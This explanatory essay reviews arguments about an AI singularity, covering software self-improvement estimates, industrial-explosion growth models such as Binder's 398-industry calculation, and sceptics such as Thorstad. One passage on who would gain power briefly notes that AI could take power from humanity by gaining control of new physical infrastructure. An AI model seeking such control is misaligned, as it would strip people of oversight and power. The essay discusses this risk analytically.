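Davidson's reply assumes that researchers can learn a lot from small models. Hans Gundlach and co-authors examined a related question in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Tadepalli, they retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the amounts of computing that leading developers use. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, while gains independent of scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

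A scale-dependent innovation may save little computing in a small model and a great deal in a large one. Some of the apparent gains from better software therefore came from having more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report annual rates from the same research: efficiency improved about 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models.

This weakens the case for an explosion on fixed chips, since part of the past improvement depended on larger training runs. It also means small experiments can miss valuable ideas. But a company whose chip supply stopped growing would still have a very large number of chips, and could keep looking for methods that work well at that scale. Gundlach and co-authors predicted large-scale effects from smaller training runs, and AI researchers might learn to do the same.

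The estimated return to research depends heavily on which measure of efficiency improvement is used. If efficiency improved only at the scale-independent rate, about 0.09 a year in continuous terms, dividing that rate by Tadepalli's figure for research staff would give a return of about 0.1. His preferred measure, the decline in computing needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, gives about 1.4.

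### What AI has done for AI research so far

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot check the individual judgements.

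Automating a quarter of the work may not speed up research much. If AI did 26 per cent of it instantly and the staff moved to the remaining 74 per cent, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude may add to that gain by helping with tasks it does not lead. Anthropic has so far found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

Staff at AI companies often report larger effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of technical workers, who thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic staff, who estimated roughly 4 times. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these gains hard to interpret, though the trend is clearly upwards. Models now generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they seldom succeed at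 complex debugging.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI ability, to test whether such gains could sustain an explosion. Past data suggest that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by 6.5 points. They assume a return to research of 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if those 6.5 points multiply effective research by about 2.7, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. They estimate from engineers' reports that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. On these figures, AI is speeding up its own development, but not enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

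Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and different inputs could easily reverse its result. In one of the estimates they list, algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. Using that figure alone would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which AI would already have passed. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. They also think the 9 per cent has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

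Such an acceleration could be narrow. AI might become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as much at work that is harder to judge. The software loop would then produce an impressive programmer, but not a system that surpassed people across all cognitive work. The acceleration might also come in spurts. Code that uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can only double its performance before further progress has to come from elsewhere.

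Tadepalli, writing in late October 2026, separates two kinds of progress that most earlier models combined. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the number of AI researchers grows, but everyone waits for humans to finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks. A software explosion needs both to improve quickly enough.

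Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon that METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates for each AI. This is the length of task the AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. He combines the growth of this horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Capability, with a return of 3.45, is then well above its threshold, while efficiency, at 1.07, is barely above its own.

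Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He cautions against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations, so he regards it as the likely bottleneck. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

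Tadepalli's model counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the chips needed for their experiments. He describes those chips as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so his result does not answer the objection that Whitfill and Wu tried to test. He also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any human, which might choose its experiments well enough to need far fewer.

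## The case for a singularity through robots and factories

Software that runs on a fixed stock of chips may stall because researchers cannot run enough experiments. More chip factories, power stations and robots would lift that limit. Writers who expect a singularity to depend on physical growth make one or both of these claims:

- AI cannot go far until the physical economy around it grows.
- Once AGI exists, robots will replace people in factories, and industry will then grow explosively.

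The second claim assumes that AGI exists, so evidence for that claim can show how fast an automated economy would grow, but not that AI needs robots to reach AGI.

### Automating the whole economy

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject the popular view that AI will change the economy mainly by automating research and development (R&D). They argue that most of a researcher's tasks require not only reasoning but also acting independently, handling several kinds of information and staying coherent over a long project. An AI that could do all of a researcher's job could therefore do most other jobs too, and automating those would probably create much more value. They also appeal to history, putting R&D's contribution to labour productivity growth at only about a fifth, according to a critic's summary in *Will explosive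 growth stem primarily from AI R&D*.

Forethought expects AI to take over research while people still do most other work. If Erdil and Barnett are right, that period will not be long. Recent evidence is mixed. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026. In the same month Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reported that he had tried to automate his own job and failed (Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). Research can apparently be partly automated sooner than other work. But Erdil and Barnett's argument is about automating the whole job, including the parts AI still cannot do.

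Where AI creates the most value is also a separate question from what AI needs in order to improve. One of the essay's two authors told a reader that he expects AI to match or exceed people in virtually every domain in the long run, and that this doesn't undermine the essay. An AI company could in principle build a superintelligence on existing chips before AI had much effect on national income.

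Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu come closer to claiming that AI needs a larger economy. Both forecast AI progress at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they called an intelligence explosion implausible but expected the economy to end up doubling every year or two.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains the reasoning behind such forecasts. An economy with twice as many workers and machines produces about twice as much. A larger economy also produces more new ideas, which raise output further. Today the supply of workers does not grow with output. If AI and robots supplied the labour, workers, machines and ideas would all grow together, and each doubling of inputs would more than double output. Epoch AI calls this strong but not conclusive evidence, since other bottlenecks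 may limit growth.

An economy that doubled every year would break so sharply with earlier trends that it would count as a singularity in the loose sense, even if no AI in it were superintelligent. Robots and factories are therefore a possible route to a singularity. Anyone who claims they are the only route must also show that software progress would stall on existing chips. This is unresolved because estimates of how well research labour can replace computing conflict.

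### Three stages after AGI

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how industry might take off in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. The number of calculations AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of algorithms doubles every year or less. Davidson and Hadshar guess that a similar doubling in robot technology takes one to four years. Robots also take longer to copy than software.

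In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People on a building site or assembly line might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch their work, advise each worker in real time and reorganise the whole operation. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better direction would make workers about twice as productive and better planning would make firms about three times as productive. Office staff who had lost their jobs would move into manual work, doubling the number of manual workers. Multiplying these three factors gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to a tenfold increase in physical output.

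That looks generous. The gains overlap, since some firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers. Workers also need equipment, and even a well-directed crew cannot pour twice as much steel from a furnace that is already busy. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder cites data showing that a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average factory. He attributes only about a third of the spread between factories to things AI could improve, such as management, which leaves a gain of little more than 10 per cent. His measure isn't directly comparable with Davidson and Hadshar's because it counts machines and materials as well as labour, but those are what an industry short of equipment would lack.

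In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including making robots. A network of factories would make the parts for machines that make the parts for other machines, so the network as a whole would reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid because existing workplaces suit human bodies, but later designs would not have to fit those workplaces.

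The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines can assemble almost any structure. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take this as a sign that the fastest possible doubling time for complex machines is days or weeks. The comparison is loose, since a fruit fly eats material that other organisms have made, whereas a factory has to start with ore.

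Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink with experience. In most industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times, and across the whole economy they halve after three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar think robots will double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months, the next three nine months, and so on. As in Solomonoff's example, these times add up to a finite total, in this case six years, so the doubling time has to reach a minimum before then.

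Whether the doubling time falls to weeks depends on more than robots. Manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so production could double many times and give manufacturers a great deal of experience. The world already makes so much steel and cement and so many power stations that their production has much less room to double. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower progress in other equipment could hold robots back. A reader of the online version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that progress could instead be faster, because more intelligent producers should learn more from each doubling than people have.

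New factories would also supply more energy and computing to AI. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited research labour could only double research output on a fixed stock of chips. If factories doubled the stock every year, that limit would also double every year. This would not necessarily speed AI up, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, partly through increased spending on hardware. An industry that doubled every year would contribute only a factor of two.

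### How fast factories can build factories

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time by comparing what factories produce with what factories are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (They print billions, but American manufacturing is about a thousand times larger than that.) If manufacturers could turn all of that value into new factories and machines, their capital would grow at this rate:

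g = 2.6 / 5.4 ≈ 0.48 a year

That gives a doubling time of 0.69 / 0.48, or about 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar get about two years because they divide 5.4 by 2.6, which leaves out the output of factories built in the meantime. Neither figure allows for depreciation. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 0.38 and the doubling time would rise to about 1.8 years.

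They then adjust for differences between today's factories and automated ones. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows growth, but robots could work day and night, and better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a doubling time of roughly a year or less. Elsewhere in the paper, they expect the first doublings to take "a few years, rather than months or decades", so the one-year estimate is less firm than it looks.

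They cite as a precedent the production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which has doubled about every two years for each product. But their makers could draw on a much larger economy for materials, power and workers. If every industry had to double at once, the mines, power stations and construction firms that supply manufacturers would have to double too. Much of manufacturing also makes goods such as food and clothing, which cannot be used as machine tools.

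### Binder's model of 398 industries

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) accounts for suppliers with input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Suppliers matter because they need machines too. Suppose machine makers need $1 of machines for every $1 of machines they produce in a year. On their own, they could grow by 100% a year. But suppose they also use 20 cents of electricity for every dollar of output, and every dollar of annual electricity output requires $5 of machines. Each extra dollar of annual machine output then requires $1 of machines in the factory and another $1 in power stations, so the growth rate halves to 50%.

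Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries. Let x be the list of their annual outputs. Each industry's output has four uses:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Table A gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. D gives the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of annual output. B(dx/dt) is therefore new capital for growing industries, and c is what households consume.

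To find the fastest growth, set c to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate g, so that dx/dt = gx. Then:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains after industries have covered their running needs and replaced worn-out equipment. The right side is the new capital that growth at rate g requires. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of (I − A − D) and dividing by g gives:

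(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

An x that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of the matrix, and 1/g is its eigenvalue. Multiplying x by the matrix changes its size but not its proportions. The Perron–Frobenius theorem identifies the eigenvalue that goes with positive output in every industry. The corresponding g is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in the best proportions.

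Those proportions differ greatly from today's. Construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. Robot-making accounts for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent, because most of the effort goes into buildings, metals and equipment.

Binder first assumes free labour, then adds other costs step by step. In the table, "emergency" means plants run around the clock, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. The last column is for plants that never stop.

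| Costs included | Growth rate a year, emergency | Growth rate a year, all 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Household consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before consumption is subtracted, output doubles every 1.2 years in the emergency case and every nine months with plants running all week. Binder expects an automated economy to grow at a rate between the two. He holds technology fixed apart from the AI and robots that replace workers, so better production methods would speed up growth. He lists several other estimates that assume full automation and agree with his, the earliest by Robin Hanson in 2001. He also cites Carl Shulman (2023) as imagining a far more radical change than most economists, who expect AI to add at most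 a few percentage points to growth.

The results are not very sensitive to delays. Binder assumes that a building takes an average of six months to become useful after its materials are committed. A two-year delay would lower the emergency growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.48, before counting the extra cost of mining and energy.

The argument is weaker on computing costs. Binder relies on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how many calculations match a human brain, which implies that one server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace more than 100 workers. Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. When Binder assumes that robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46. A hundredfold error in the cost of computing would still be within Carlsmith's range and would slow growth much more.

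Consumption makes a large difference because anything that people eat or enjoy cannot become a factory. Binder uses a standard economic formula for how much a society would choose to save:

growth rate with consumption = (g − ρ) / η

The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value future consumption, and η measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption. Setting ρ to 0.1 and η to 1.5 reproduces his results. These values are choices rather than facts about production, and a government preparing for war might consume far less.

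### Why a six-week payback does not mean a six-week doubling

Binder calculates that a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 to produce could pay for itself in about six weeks. This assumes the robot works all 8,760 hours in a year and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour, which makes its work worth about $260,000 a year. Humanoids have cost far more than $30,000, but makers expect prices to fall with mass production. Tesla's reported target for its Optimus robot is $20,000.

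The payback period measures how soon a robot earns the price of another one, not how soon industry can produce that robot along with its share of new factories, mines and power stations. The free-labour row in Binder's table shows how much this difference matters. Free workers would be even better than workers that repay their cost in six weeks, yet the economy would still grow at only 0.85 a year in the emergency case, because all the other equipment would then limit growth.

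Davidson and Hadshar found the same problem in their own payback calculation. They assumed a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in about five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small part of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads the cost of the building and machinery over perhaps ten years of production. For the number of robots to double in a year, their earnings must cover the cost of new factories within that year, which raises the factory cost per robot about tenfold. This and the expense of very fast construction raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year because they expect AI to cut the cost of human planning and design.

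Delays matter more as growth gets faster. Binder shows this with a simplified economy in which capital would grow at rate h if every machine started work immediately. If each machine starts work after a delay of τ years, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = he^(−gτ)

A six-week payback corresponds to an h of about 8.7 a year, which would double the stock of robots in roughly four weeks. With a six-month delay, g falls to about 2.5 and the doubling time rises to more than three months, even if materials and power are unlimited. Further cuts in the cost of robots would then make little difference unless builders also shortened the delay.

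### Starting from today's economy

Binder's main growth rates assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries for that growth. The United States has too many shops and offices, and too few makers of machinery and metals. Binder's August 2026 essay models the transition with 71 industries. In the model, electricity generation takes about four years to double after full automation becomes possible, and about two more to double again. Generation grows slowly because power stations are expensive and electricity is already a large part of the economy. The number of robots rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

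At first, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise and factories might hire more people. An industrial explosion could therefore begin with shortages and full employment, and observers might mistake it for an ordinary investment boom.

A short calculation shows how little the transition depends on how much people invest at the start. Suppose an automated sector grows at 0.6 a year, needs capital worth two years of its output, and also receives a share s of the existing economy's output as investment each year. If the existing economy stays the same size, the automated sector catches up with it after:

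t = ln(1 + 1.2/s) / 0.6 years

The wait is 4.3 years with an investment share of 10 per cent, about 8 years with 1 per cent, and about 12 years with 0.1 per cent. A hundredfold cut in the initial investment makes the wait less than three times as long, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment.

The first two parts of Binder's series assume that robots would copy today's production methods. In the third part, he asks how much faster growth would be with methods suited to cheap labour and very high returns on capital. Factories would not need offices or vehicles with driver's cabs. Builders would also choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasted 30 years, so most of the machine's output would come when it was tiny compared with the economy.

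Older American production methods are better suited to rapid growth. Binder calculates that the free-labour growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital used per unit of output. If robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and simpler equipment may be a better investment than a modern one with five workers. Binder therefore lets his model choose between methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 comparable products. Combining this with his other adjustments, he estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

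This range is less reliable than the original estimate. Some of the limits on how cheaply firms could build equipment are guesses by the AI model Claude, and Binder says they are not based on empirical figures. He also has not recalculated the effect of poorer ores for the new mix of materials. But the historical comparison supports his central premise. The American economy of 1947 had enough equipment to grow much faster than it did, if it could also have manufactured workers.

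### Chips, customers and delays

Chip factories could be a bottleneck, because they are among the most complex factories in the world and take years to build. Responding to readers, Binder argued that semiconductors make up only a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could compensate for long delays by building more of them. He admitted he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. He also said that computing costs 1,000 times higher than he assumes could slow growth a lot, though he expects they would soon fall.

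His answer works better for a mature automated economy than for its first few years, when there are no spare chip factories. It also works better for industry than for AI, because an economy can double its output of steel and excavators while the supply of the most advanced chips grows more slowly. In that case, the industrial explosion would do little to advance the intelligence explosion.

There would be plenty of demand for the first few doublings of output, which partly answers the objection that nobody would buy so much. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Factory owners would also buy machines from one another to expand. Beyond that point, selling people more goods such as cars couldn't keep the economy doubling every year for long, so growth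 would depend on somebody wanting enormous amounts of something else, such as weapons or computing. Binder's equations don't include this demand, so they show only what the economy could produce. Demand also depends on who owns the robots, since people who have lost their wages can buy little without some other income.

Economists often point out that new technologies spread slowly. Binder replies that a lag of a few years hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, because they could fit into existing jobs. This is convincing for office work but less so for factories, which need land, permits and grid connections. The fast construction times in the third part of his series assume that AGI removes regulatory delays entirely.

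Some physical tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before more workers were needed. The economists Jones and Tonetti, however, expect such "weak links" to make the acceleration remarkably slow.

### Restraint and competition

Binder thinks governments would find it very hard to stop an industrial explosion by banning it. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring state. If the United States refused the technology and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing AI and robots, and countries would be tempted to break the ban for as long as it lasted. The figures for the transition strengthen this argument, because a country that put only 1 per cent of its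 output into an automated sector could double its total output in about eight years.

But the argument assumes that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere". Advanced chips currently depend on suppliers in a few countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so a small group of governments might be able to deny them to everyone else for some time. Countries also don't always choose to grow as fast as they can, even when rivals are growing faster. Competition makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will reinvest nearly everything they produce, as the highest growth rates require.

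Grilo (2026), introducing a repost of the Forethought podcast episode with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This criticism is fair because the growth rate follows from the tables only if AI and robots can do all the work the tables cover at a reasonable cost. Binder partly agrees, and argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology.

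Even if full automation happens, growth models may not predict its effects reliably. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, an economist debating Besiroglu warned that the further a model goes beyond the conditions it was designed for, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter. Besiroglu replied that growth has accelerated before, notably in the industrial revolution. Binder's method has one impressive success. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used his tables to predict American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But that forecast covered five years in an economy whose structure remained broadly similar, whereas Binder's fastest-growing economy devotes 16 times as large a share of its output to machinery as the present one.

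### Who would gain power

Military strength depends heavily on industrial capacity, so whoever automated first could gain a lasting advantage. If output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Population would matter less, because robots could make the weapons and, increasingly, use them. A small country with automated industry could outproduce a much more populous country without it.

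In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage, which could let a country that lost the race to AGI still win the race to industrial dominance. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion that includes chip production to be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states, which combine a strong industrial base with permissive regulation. Such an explosion would also spread power across more firms than a software explosion, because mine owners, builders and equipment makers would all control something AI needed.

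Within countries, power would probably become more concentrated. Binder argues that governments have had to pay attention to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and he thinks full automation could put every government in that position. The owners of the machines might also lose control to AI. Many of the ways AI could take power from humanity involve gaining control of new physical infrastructure, so Davidson and Hadshar expect a faster industrial explosion to make this possible sooner.

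## The case that physical limits stop it short

A singularity needs growth to continue for many doublings, whether AI improves through software or through factories. Sceptics say growth seldom lasts that long. Some expect research to become too difficult, some expect environmental damage to come before a singularity can, and some think economists predict explosive growth only because of the assumptions they make.

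### Thorstad's burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He attacks only the growth that advocates expect to follow. His argument has five steps:

- A singularity requires the general intelligence of machines to grow at an accelerating rate, through several powers of ten.
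- Growth like that is so unusual that only very strong evidence could make it credible.
- Several tendencies work against it. Good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks hold up whole processes, physical constraints close off ways to improve, and intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing behind it.
- The leading philosophical arguments for a singularity do not overcome these tendencies.
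- For now, therefore, nobody should place much confidence in a singularity.

Physical constraints are one part of this cumulative case. Thorstad argues that advocates of a singularity need much better evidence than they have given, but he does not claim that physical constraints make one impossible.

How much evidence people who predict a singularity need depends on how much growth they predict, and Thorstad has very fast growth in mind. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers even exponential growth often too slow to count as a singularity. He points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years. But that would still be a drastic break with earlier trends, and the loose sense of "singularity" requires nothing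 more. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, also defines it as a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence, which doesn't have to become infinite.

In *rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, Tom Davidson and a co-author similarly separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has better arguments behind it and faces weaker objections, yet is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk on the same criticism, takes the similar view that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

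Writers define weak and strong singularities differently. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) calls a singularity weak if machines exceed human intelligence, and strong only if it meets the strict mathematical definition.

### Reasons for growth to slow

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going, doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject rather than the researcher.

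Chips went through about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. If each doubling of computing also doubled the number of AI researchers, effort would grow much faster than difficulty. Drug research has no such loop, because a new drug does not produce more chemists. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, since chipmakers also needed ever more expensive equipment, which extra researchers can't replace. Still, progress can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, and the estimated returns to software research do not rule that out.

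The bottleneck objection has a similar weakness. If nine tenths of a process became instant and the rest stayed the same, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. Thorstad notes that better hardware depends on mines, factories, equipment and power supplies, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. That seems right, but even a tenfold speed-up would be enormous. The slow part may also shrink as AI learns to do more of it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in its model if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

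Thorstad also draws his examples of physical constraints from chips. Packing more transistors into a circuit means pushing more energy through it, which can make it overheat. New factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the width of an atom, so quantum effects interfere. He infers that every way of improving AI will eventually meet such obstacles, and that growth will slow while engineers look for a way around them. His argument gives little indication of when this will happen, since AI chips kept delivering more calculations per dollar after one trend in chip design ended.

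His last reason is that large increases in computing have led to small gains in performance. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

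How damaging this is depends on the scale of measurement. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means a hundred to one. A linear rise in a program's rating is therefore an exponential rise in its odds against a fixed opponent. But Thorstad is right that advocates should explain what they mean by intelligence growing a thousandfold.

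Models of the software loop mostly avoid the problem by measuring research labour instead of intelligence. This creates another difficulty, because they usually assume that doubling the number of copies of an AI doubles the research they do. In a discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a critic objected that identical copies would share blind spots, and doubted that five copies of a chatbot would produce ideas five times as good. The reply was that copies can work on different tasks at once, while a company that keeps hiring has to settle for less and less talented people.

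Tadepalli partly supports the critic. A model that counts only the quantity of labour implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's early language models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. More copies of an AI may therefore do little unless each copy is good enough at research.

### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

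Chalmers's argument rests on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose ability differed only slightly from an average person's but who designed something far more important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when there were many easy discoveries to make. He adds that using Turing as evidence confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but far worse at designing such systems.

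Bostrom's argument uses an equation:

dI/dt = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom models the growth rate of an AI's intelligence, I, as optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (the effort each unit of improvement takes). If effort rises in proportion to I and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, which gives dI/dt = kI². He bases this on Moore's law, assuming that capacity doubled every 18 months while effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that effort did not stay constant, as the 18-fold fall in research productivity shows.

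This is a good correction, but an explosion needs less than Bostrom assumed. He set the exponent r in the feedback equation at 2, but any value above 1 is enough, so an argument that r is not 2 doesn't rule out an explosion at 1.1. Chalmers was also writing in 2010 and Bostrom in 2014, before researchers had estimated returns to AI research from data. Even if their arguments fail, that doesn't settle what those estimates imply.

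### The ecological argument

In *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity* (2017), Kent Peacock of the University of Lethbridge argues that writers such as Kurzweil greatly underestimate how much technology depends on a healthy biosphere, as well as the dangers of climate change and species loss. A society facing scarce resources and a damaged climate may be unable to keep developing advanced technology. Peacock concludes that people cannot rely on hypothetical advances in AI to rescue them and should instead encourage human ingenuity, which has helped the species through earlier crises.

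Ecological damage would stop a singularity only if it disabled chip factories, power grids or the societies that run them before AI could carry on its own research. Climate damage accumulates over decades, whereas advocates of the software route expect the decisive period to last months or a few years. Unless society breaks down soon, ecological damage is more likely to delay that route than to block it. Peacock's practical advice is still sound, because no government can base its climate policy on an AI that does not yet exist.

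His argument is a stronger objection to the route through factories. An economy that grew at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year would be about 400 times its present size after a decade. That growth would put enormous pressure on the biosphere unless pollution and land use per unit of output fell almost as fast as output rose. AI could also cause the damage sooner by speeding up extraction and consumption, even while it made individual processes more efficient.

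*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) makes a related argument from thermodynamics. It contends that people pay too much attention to algorithms and chip supplies, and that the ultimate bottleneck will be physical if computing keeps growing exponentially. That condition matters because the software route does not depend on such growth.

### The economic argument and the AK model

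The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu on whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, output would double every two to three years. Economists often describe output with this equation:

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α is 0.4, doubling capital alone raises output by only about 32 per cent, because there are too few workers to use the extra machines.

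If AI can do all the work, labour becomes a kind of capital. Setting α to 1 removes L and leaves Y = AK, which gives the AK model its name. Suppose owners reinvest a share s of output each year, and a share δ of capital wears out. Capital then grows at the rate:

g = sA − δ

If α is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same however large K becomes. If α is slightly below 1, the growth rate eventually falls towards zero. If α is slightly above 1, growth accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. The Foundation calls this sensitivity a knife edge and says the explosive forecasts are a trivial consequence of it.

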